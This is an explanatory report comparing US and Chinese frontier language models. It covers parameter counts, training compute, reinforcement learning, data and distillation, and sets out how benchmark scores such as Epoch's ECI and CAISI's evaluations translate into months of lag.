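# Why leading US AI models outperform Chinese ones: model size, training compute, reinforcement learning and data

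## What goes into a frontier model, and what are the rival explanations of the US lead?

A large language model is a program that writes text, computer code and much else by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since 2023, the most capable models have all come from the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months over that period. The leading American developers are OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai (GLM), and MiniMax.

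Explanations of the US lead usually involve one or more of four inputs: model size, training compute, the amount or quality of reinforcement learning, and data. Knowing how a lab makes a model helps in judging between them. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, is no longer near the frontier, but it is a convenient example because the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives its size, its token count and much of its recipe, details that the top US labs do not publish for their flagships.

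### From raw text to a finished model

A new model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out more or less random. In the first stage, pretraining, the lab feeds the network text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Over trillions of such steps the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, because these help it predict the next token. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that much of what a model has learned is stored in its weights, and that American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers. Moonshot pretrained K2 on 15.5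 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and reference material, then released the weights for anyone to download.

After pretraining, a model continues text well but is a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with three more questions. The lab therefore fine-tunes it on prompts paired with good responses. For K2, Moonshot used an older Kimi model and several in-house specialist models to write candidate responses, then used other models or human judges to filter them. It put more work into tool use, the ability to call outside software during a task. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. It then simulated users and agents working through tasks with these tools and kept only the runs that a judging model rated successful against written criteria, which produced tens of thousands of training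 examples.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Moonshot's tasks for K2 included mathematics problems with known answers, logic puzzles and programming problems with tests that the code must pass. For software engineering, Moonshot turned GitHub bug reports and proposed code changes into exercises, and built a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated test machines at once. Moonshot discarded mathematics and logic problems that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed, because it learns little from either. For creative writing and other work with no checkable answer, K2 compared pairs of its own outputs and picked the better one.

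Labs refer to everything after pretraining as post-training. Nearly all the disagreement about RL and data concerns what happens there.

### Size and training compute

"Size" means the number of parameters, but most of today's large models have two such numbers because they use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of the network contains many small sub-networks (the experts), and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, an early and simple example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It has 47 billion parameters in total, but only 13 billion are active for any one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the amount of computation depends on the active count, while memory use and the capacity to store knowledge depend on the total.

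K2 takes the design much further. Each token passes through 8 of 384 routed experts, so only about 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters, roughly 3%, are active. K2 closely follows DeepSeek-V3's architecture but has 54% more total parameters and 13% fewer active ones. Which model is bigger therefore depends on which parameters are counted, and popular comparisons often leave this unclear.

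Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. A standard approximation for pretraining is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from counting. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For K2:

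C = 6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia's H800 chips. A single H800 would need about 240 years to train K2 if it sustained 400 trillion operations a second, which is a reasonable assumption. Labs use thousands of chips at once and finish in weeks or months.

The rule gives a lower bound on the compute that goes into a model. It leaves out fine-tuning, RL and the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Another large omission is failed runs and experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of the computing budget at AI labs goes to experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on them than on their final training runs. A claim that US labs have ten times the compute therefore means different things depending on whether it refers to the compute used for one finished model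 or all the compute a company can draw on.

### Why the four inputs are hard to separate

A model's size multiplied by the amount of its training data determines the compute needed to train it. With a fixed amount of compute, a lab can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. To increase both, it needs more chips or more time. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Korean team planned its A.X K2 model within such a limit. The team had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, estimated how many operations that allowed, and then chose an architecture to fit. With the compute it used for its own K2 model, Moonshot could have doubled the active parameters to 65 billion only by cutting the training text to under 8 trillion tokens.

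Total parameters also matter, though they do not appear in the formula. When Moonshot held the active parameters fixed and added experts, the larger models made better predictions for the same compute. At K2's ratio of 48 experts for every one in use, a model needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a given accuracy of prediction than it did at a ratio of 8, and 1.15 times less than at a ratio of 32. The test runs were thousands of times smaller than K2's own training, so the exact figures may not carry over, but adding experts acts like adding compute. It also requires more memory and harder engineering, which is why Moonshot stopped at a ratio of 48.

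RL uses compute too, because the model generates text, often a great deal of it, each time it attempts a task. A model with more active parameters uses more compute per attempt. RL also depends on the earlier stages of training, because a model that never solves a problem has no successful attempts to learn from.

The boundary between RL and data mostly depends on how you classify things. A programming exercise with its tests is data that somebody had to find, write or buy, and some of the tests for K2's programming problems came from the pretraining text. A lab can also use compute to produce data. Moonshot used another model to write ten reworded versions of a set of encyclopedia text. Training an early version of K2 on these, instead of showing it the original ten times, raised its accuracy on a test of factual recall from about 24% to 29%.

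In practice labs change everything together. Between K2 and its successor K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot went from 1.04 trillion to 2.8 trillion total parameters and from about 33 billion to 104 billion active ones. It also adopted a new architecture, revised its data and training recipes, and ran RL at several levels of reasoning effort. *Kimi K3* (2026) credits the changes in architecture, data and training recipe with a roughly 2.5-fold gain in how efficiently compute turns into capability, but gives only one combined figure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much each change contributed to K3's improvement over K2. Comparing Chinese models with US ones is harder still, because most of the US figures are missing.

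### Who argues for what

Compute has the most explicit backing. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that it is "the biggest factor" in which companies can compete at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay argues that a clever method closes such a gap only if it helps the poorer labs more than the richer ones, and most methods help both. It calls the evidence limited and does not rule out a surprise. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a US government commission, similarly credits "advantages in compute" for keeping the top American models a step ahead. TIME cites America's control of AI chips and its larger share of top researchers, a fifth input that affects all the others.

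Hardly anyone argues that size fully explains the US lead, but Moonshot comes closest to making it a central part of the explanation. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, in the newsletter genaiassembling, the company reasoned that makers of open-weight models had moved fast on RL and longer reasoning while staying near one trillion parameters, and that the gap to the best closed models would keep widening if they remained there. Moonshot built K3 in response. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, likewise thinks that GLM-5 improved on GLM-4.7 largely because Zhipu doubled the total parameter count. Both arguments rest on Chinese models, and neither establishes that US models are ahead because they are larger.

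Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the case for reinforcement learning (RL). He writes that "the real capabilities leaps" come from RL on tasks with checkable answers. He says the hard part is building varied tasks that a model cannot cheat on, along with reliable ways to score them, and that each lab has to do this for itself.

Gradient Flow argues that Chinese labs have relied on the outputs of stronger Western models when they should have invested in their own data pipelines, and that this limits how good their models can get. Millidge describes the American alternative, in which companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay experts in medicine, finance or mathematics to solve problems and write down their reasoning. He doubts this advantage will last, since China has plenty of experts and could hire them.

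Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and formerly built open models at the research institute Ai2, sees K3 as the work of a lab executing well on "data, algorithms, architecture, tools, environments" all at once, rather than the result of any single factor, with far fewer resources than its American competitors. Dylan Patel of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis takes a similar view in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to question their compute advantage*, crediting a talented small team and strong research with making up for much of the compute deficit. Both views explain why the gap is small, but they are compatible with almost any account of why it exists.

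Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is another explanation for how China keeps up. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distilling US models on an industrial scale, using millions of exchanges with them, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes new threats from the Trump administration amid accusations of intellectual property theft. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* allows that distillation might explain near-parity on less compute, but considers it likely only a partial factor. Lambert and Millidge both think its role has been exaggerated.

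### A combined view, and what it assumes

Taken together, the arguments about compute, RL and data suggest that these three produce the US lead and that parameter count does not. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), makes the point about size most clearly. He finds at most two moments in about five years when progress departed from its earlier trend: the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 and, more debatably, the takeoff of AI agents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He writes that both were "unrelated to model size". But he also expects the much larger models in development at US labs to be in a different class altogether, so he has some reservations about this view.

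The combined view needs four premises.

1. US models are not larger by enough to matter, or their extra parameters add little.
2. US labs use much more compute, and better methods cannot make up for the shortfall on the Chinese side.
3. US labs do more reinforcement learning, or do it better, and the difference shows in what the models can do.
4. US labs have data that Chinese labs cannot buy, build or extract from American models.

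Each of the last three explanations depends on two claims, that US labs have more of something and that this difference produces their lead. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, Millidge may well be right that RL produces the big jumps in capability, but if Chinese labs do RL equally well, it explains none of the gap.

The first two premises are also in tension. Under the 6ND rule, a lab that uses ten times the compute for pretraining must use more active parameters, more tokens or both. For compute to matter and size not to, the extra compute must go mainly into training on more text, RL and experiments.

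Some evidence already points against the third premise. In July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put K3 about six months behind the closed frontier overall, "with the post-training closer and the pre-training farther out". This is one well-informed observer's judgment of one model. If it holds more widely, Chinese labs have come closest in post-training, the stage that includes RL, and the larger part of the gap is in pretraining, which depends on model size, compute and text.

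## How far behind are Chinese models, and does the answer depend on the test?

Mowshowitz's six-month estimate for Kimi K3 is one of many. Estimates published in the spring and summer of 2026 put the best Chinese models between about five weeks and about ten months behind the US frontier, and estimates for a single model sometimes differed several-fold. Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests, and some comes from how people convert a difference in scores into a length of time.

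### Turning scores into months

People usually measure the lag by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding how long ago a US model first reached it. No US model is likely to have exactly that score, so they have to use one with a nearby score. The first US model above the Chinese one gives a low estimate of the lag, and the last one below it gives a high estimate. scaling01 reports both. On Epoch AI's index, K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, scored between GPT-5.3-Codex (February 5) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5). Those models were 161 and 133 days old at the time, so the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. scaling01 also fits a trend line through each country's leading models and measures the time between the lines, which reduces the effect of chance in release dates. This method gives a lag of 6.1 months.

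A forward-looking lag is the time Chinese labs will need to reach the level the US has now, so it is a forecast. If the US leads by g points and both countries improve steadily, at u points a month for the US and c for China, then

backward lag = g / u

forward lag = g / c

The two measures agree only when both countries improve at the same speed. If the US improves faster, the forward lag is longer. scaling01 calculated the forward lag for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April 2026. His trend line for Chinese models reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Mythos Preview's score is an estimate, converted from Anthropic's in-house version of the index. A separate trend line for Moonshot alone reaches it on December 23, 2026, so that forecast can soon be checked.

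The lag also depends on the day it is measured, and it is shortest on the day a Chinese model is released. A model that is 95 days behind at release is 195 days behind a hundred days later, unless a better Chinese model has replaced it.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* notes that no benchmark can separate a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%. Models now pass through the range in between quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* deals with this by splitting recent history into eras, each with its own benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead puts all the benchmarks on one scale, using the statistical framework of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

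The method is a form of item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 145 would score 27% and a model at 155 would score 73%. Models at 170 and 180 would score 98% and 99.8%, so the benchmark would barely distinguish them. A computer searches for the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (s) that best reproduce all the known scores. The models need not have taken the same tests, as long as the tests they took overlap enough to link them. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130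 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

Epoch AI finds that the lag on this index has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. In a more recent comparison, Epoch AI (2026) finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. Although that comparison is not between China and the US, the best open-weight models were Chinese for most of 2026. They were also a fair stand-in for Chinese models generally. On April 20, 2026, for example, Moonshot released the open Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, and Alibaba previewed its closed flagship, Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2.

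Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of five ECI points on September 1. It also estimates a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. These two quite different measures of capability give similar results for open models in 2026.

These figures are imprecise. The interval around K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap itself. For K3, scaling01 computed a preliminary score of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Compared with Epoch AI's scores for US models, the low end of that interval implies a lag of about seven months and the high end about three. Converting points to months is also approximate. Epoch AI likens its eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

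Comparing models by ECI also assumes that one number can describe a model. If a model is unusually good at coding and unusually weak at mathematics, its ECI depends on which tests are used. K3 seems to roughly fit this description.

### Kimi K3 on different tests

When Moonshot announced K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. It beat Claude Fable 5, then the strongest US model on general release, on 12. K3 also did well on some outside tests. It ranked first in a public contest for building web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing efficient low-level code for AI chips.

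The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, combines several benchmarks using weights the company chooses. K3 scored 57, third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had been out for 37 days and Opus 4.8 for 49, so the lag on this index was 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's private collection of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

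The mix of tasks in the tests explains much of this. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 covered vision or agent work (tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps), and none covered long documents, cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 considers a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

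He also tested, more or less by accident, whether K3 does unusually well on the Artificial Analysis index. Before enough results were in to compute K3's ECI, he predicted it from K3's Artificial Analysis score, using the relationship between the two indexes across earlier models. The prediction was 158.3, nearly three points above the 155.5 he later computed. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is within the prediction's margin of error, so it is only weak evidence that K3 does unusually well on the Artificial Analysis index.

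The measured lag also depends on how scores are combined. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as an item-response estimate across the company's own evaluations. K3 was 95 days behind on that index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka uses the planned release date of K3's weights, about eleven days after the model was announced. Measured to the announcement instead, the lag is nearly three months, about twice the lag on the company's other index.

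### The US government's eight months

One of the longer estimates comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a testing center in the US Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five subject areas and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's statistical model is a simpler relative of Epoch AI's. It works on single questions and has no slope, so the chance that model i solves question j depends only on capability minus difficulty:

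p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI reports capability on a scale where a 200-point increase roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

The individual scores, in percent, are more informative than the total:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
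|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |

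In mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 matches or nearly matches Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. It trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's own report, which did not cover those three benchmarks, suggests a lag of about two months. On CAISI's full set of tests, DeepSeek V4 is level with GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

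There is a reasonable case against CAISI's figure. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the same DeepSeek model only 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight, and cybersecurity and abstract puzzles have one benchmark each. Among these nine tests, the three on which DeepSeek V4 does badly therefore carry half the total weight, while the three mathematics contests share a fifth. Another equally defensible weighting would give a shorter lag. CAISI also ran the agent tasks with one generic agent program and a cap on tokens, which handicaps any model that needs many tokens to do its best work. Finally, CAISI is part of the government of one of the two competing countries.

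Some of these objections are unconvincing. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of them to rule out a faulty setup. The mathematics contests should count for little anyway, because every model in the table scores above 90% on them. The objection about weights is the strongest. Eight months is a good estimate of DeepSeek V4's lag on newer and harder tasks of the kinds CAISI chose, but it probably overstates the lag on much of the work people do with such models.

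### Cybersecurity

Government testers have looked at cybersecurity most closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared two Chinese models with earlier US ones on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as US models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind. On a simulated company network, where an attacker must chain 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

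K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the best US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which raises distillation as a possible explanation. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in about 20. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the whole attack once in ten tries.

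The two institutes call the result preliminary. K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide, and the institutes did not estimate its lag in months. They tested the US models without safeguards, which is right for measuring capability, but ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference. K3 also uses many tokens, and on the simulated network it may have reached the limit of 100 million per attempt while it was still making progress.

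### Public and private tests

DeepSeek V4 scored poorly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and neither benchmark's test questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, examines whether keeping questions private affects the lag in general, using nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For each benchmark, it sets a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Across about 110 such measurements, the lag is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Counting only Chinese open models changes these figures little from mid-2024 on.

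Several things could make the gap wider on private tests. The most obvious is that public questions leak into training data, or that labs tune their models toward tests they can see, either of which would raise public scores without making the model equally better at anything else. People who run private tests also often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer, and instead use a third-party host that may run the model slightly wrong. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, and US labs may have seen some of the ARC puzzles when testers ran them on the labs' servers, so US scores on those two tests may be too high. The private tests also cover different subjects. All three benchmarks in the analysis's "reasoning" category are private, so a Chinese weakness in reasoning would look the same as an effect of secrecy.

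Two results suggest that the kind of task matters at least as much as whether the test is private. Artificial Analysis has a fully private benchmark of office work, AA-Briefcase, in which models produce spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of input files. The company's article *Kimi K3* reports that K3 came second with a rating of 1543, just behind Fable 5 at 1574 and well ahead of Opus 4.8 at 1347. K3 took nearly an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Because the benchmark is private, K3 is unlikely to have been trained on the answers. K3 did badly on ExploitBench, even though that benchmark is public.

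An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also had uneven results. CAISI (2025) found that it scored 93% on a mathematics contest, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but solved only 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspects that Chinese models generalize less well. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so is not a neutral party, sees a brittleness in K3 that suggests tuning to benchmarks. He also reads the larger gap on the UK institute's simulated network as a sign that open models lack some general ability. The evidence fits his view, but it also fits a more mundane explanation, that Chinese labs have trained hard on coding and office tasks and not yet on exploit development or research mathematics. Telling the two apart would take tests of a kind that no lab has trained for, and those are scarce. Under either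 explanation, a short lag on a popular public benchmark is weak evidence of a short lag elsewhere.

### The picture in December 2026

The leading US models are now Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Moonshot announced its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October. On December 3, Raschka put Fable 5.2 at 368 on the Progress Index and K3.1 Pro at 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag between open and closed models doesn't only reflect a difference between countries.

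A backward-looking lag also doesn't measure how far the frontier has moved since. K3.1 Pro's lag would be 93 days whether Fable 5.2 scored 340 or 500. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) ranked the model fourth on the separate Intelligence Index, with 55 points. By early December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Neither figure is comparable with K3's 57 in July, because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests since then. K3 scored 44 on the October version.

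K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 that improved much more on some tests than on others. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests extended work at a computer's command line, and from 58% to 95% on one cybersecurity benchmark. It gained much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where it rose from 47% to 52% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. On a physics test it rose from 23% to 25%, against 32% for Opus 5.5. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scores 38% in scientific computing, against 63% for Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot therefore appears to have caught up on the command-line test but to be far behind in scientific computing.

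### Models that labs have not released

All these estimates count from the day a model became available to outsiders. For explaining the US lead, it would be better to know when each lab first had the capability:

true lag = measured lag + US delay − Chinese delay

where the delay is the time between having a model and releasing it. Outsiders rarely know either delay, but the US one can be long. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026. Selected organizations got it on April 7, and the public got Fable 5, a model of about the same strength, on June 9, which was 105 days after the first internal use. scaling01 warns that the February version may not have been identical to the later one. He also thinks that US labs test for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add about a month to the true gap.

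Including the unreleased Mythos Preview lengthens the forward lag, because Chinese labs then have further to go. It does not change K3's backward lag, because K3 falls well short of Mythos and that lag depends only on when US labs passed K3's level.

The measured gap can also shrink without any Chinese progress if US labs delay releasing finished models. In July, scaling01 suspected that this was happening. He presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and expected that releasing them would end all talk of China catching up. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, and K3.1 Pro matched it on the Progress Index when its weights came out 64 days later. If Fable 5.1 already existed by mid-July, K3.1 Pro was about 110 days behind on that index.

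## Do US labs lead because their models are bigger?

Total parameter count probably doesn't explain the US lead. As far as outsiders can tell, the leading US and Chinese models had similar totals for much of 2026, though the US figures are mostly guesses. The figures also don't cover active parameters, and US models may well use more of those.

### What Chinese labs have published

Chinese flagship models roughly quadrupled in size in about a year and a half. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and the R1 reasoning model built on it have 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Moonshot passed one trillion with Kimi K2 in July 2025. In 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5 with 744 billion parameters (February), DeepSeek released V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion (April), and Moonshot released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion (July). Three days after K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion, according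 to Tunguz (2026).

Even with this much information, outsiders can get the number of active parameters wrong. K3 sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts. At launch, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, which is exactly 16/896 of the 2.8 trillion total. The configuration Moonshot later published shows 104 billion, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The fraction doesn't account for the parts of the network that every token passes through, such as the attention layers. Outsiders don't know the total parameter count or the number of experts for the top US models.

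### What people have said about US models

Elon Musk is the main exception to the secrecy. He told investors that xAI's Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That means Grok 3 and Grok 4 have about 3 trillion each.

The most useful clue to the size of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is a remark by Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports him saying that a model Cursor was training was about the same size as Opus and GPT. Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* puts Cursor's model at roughly 1.5 trillion parameters and names GPT-5.5 as the OpenAI model in the comparison. scaling01 thinks Truell more likely meant Opus 4.8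 and GPT-5.4, and that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are closer to 3 trillion parameters. Cursor works with these models constantly, but neither report explains how Truell would know their sizes.

The evidence that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters is much weaker. AInauten traced the figure to an article on the site Geeky Gadgets and found no announcement or paper behind it. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count among the details Anthropic did not disclose about Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

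### Inferring size from speed and price

A larger model is slower and more expensive to run, other things being equal. To produce the next token, the chips have to read the model's parameters out of memory. When they serve many users at once, those users' tokens between them need nearly all the experts, so the chips read nearly the whole model on each pass. Ignoring other overheads, the top speed for each user is

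tokens per second = m × B / (P × b)

where B is the combined memory bandwidth of the chips, P the number of parameters, b the bytes used to store each one and m the number of tokens produced per pass. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips can read about 576 terabytes a second. A 10-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter could therefore make about 58 passes a second. Models can also draft several tokens ahead and check them together. At three tokens per pass, the limit would be about 170 tokens a second.

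Outsiders estimating a model's size from its speed can see only the speed and have to guess everything else. Even the speed figures can disagree. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists Kimi K3's output speed as 32.9 tokens a second, while *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives 62. The slower figure would make the model seem about twice as large. Prompt length also complicates comparisons between companies. Epoch AI found that the delay before GPT-5.6 models start answering rises more and more steeply as prompts get longer, and that Claude models behave very differently.

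Price is also a poor guide to model size, because it includes a profit margin that outsiders don't know. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Opus 4.8 costs $5 and $25. If price were proportional to size and Opus 4.8 had 1.5 trillion parameters, K3 would have 0.9 trillion, about a third of its real size. Anthropic's own prices are hard to interpret too. It charged about five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus, which led some people to conclude that Mythos was about five times larger, but Mythos 5 launched at twice the Opus price. Anthropic may have made the model smaller, moved it to better chips or accepted a lower margin.

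### Inferring size from memory

A newer approach is to test how much a model remembers. Reasoning can't recover the year a small museum opened, so a model has to store that fact somewhere in its parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and gave them to 93 open models of known size. Accuracy A rises with the logarithm of the parameter count N:

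A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 percentage points to a model's score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 75.1%, so by this formula GPT-5.5 is about three times as large (10^(7.5/15.9) ≈ 3). Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score much better than active parameters do.

The method's 90% margin of error is about threefold in each direction, and only two of the calibration models have more than about a trillion parameters. The method is also unreliable when a model declines to answer. Its estimate for Opus 4.8 is 0.24 trillion, less than a fifth of its estimate for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the lower figure to more frequent refusals. But Li's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4, 2.1 and 2.0 trillion, are reasonably close to Musk's figure of 3 trillion.

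*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead estimates a model's minimum size by having it supply the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible. The estimated minimums are 433 billion parameters for Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. For mixture-of-experts models of known size, the estimated minimum was between 11% and 86% of the true size, so these bounds rule out very little.

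The table compares the US and Chinese figures. "Inferred" covers calculations from a model's behavior and comparisons by people outside the company. Ranges in brackets are Li's 90% intervals.

| Model | Released | Total parameters (trillions) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 | Disclosed by Musk |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 | Disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.6 (0.5–5.1) | Inferred by Li |
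| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.1 (0.3–3.4) | Inferred by Li |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.5 | Inferred from Truell's remark |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 | Disclosed |
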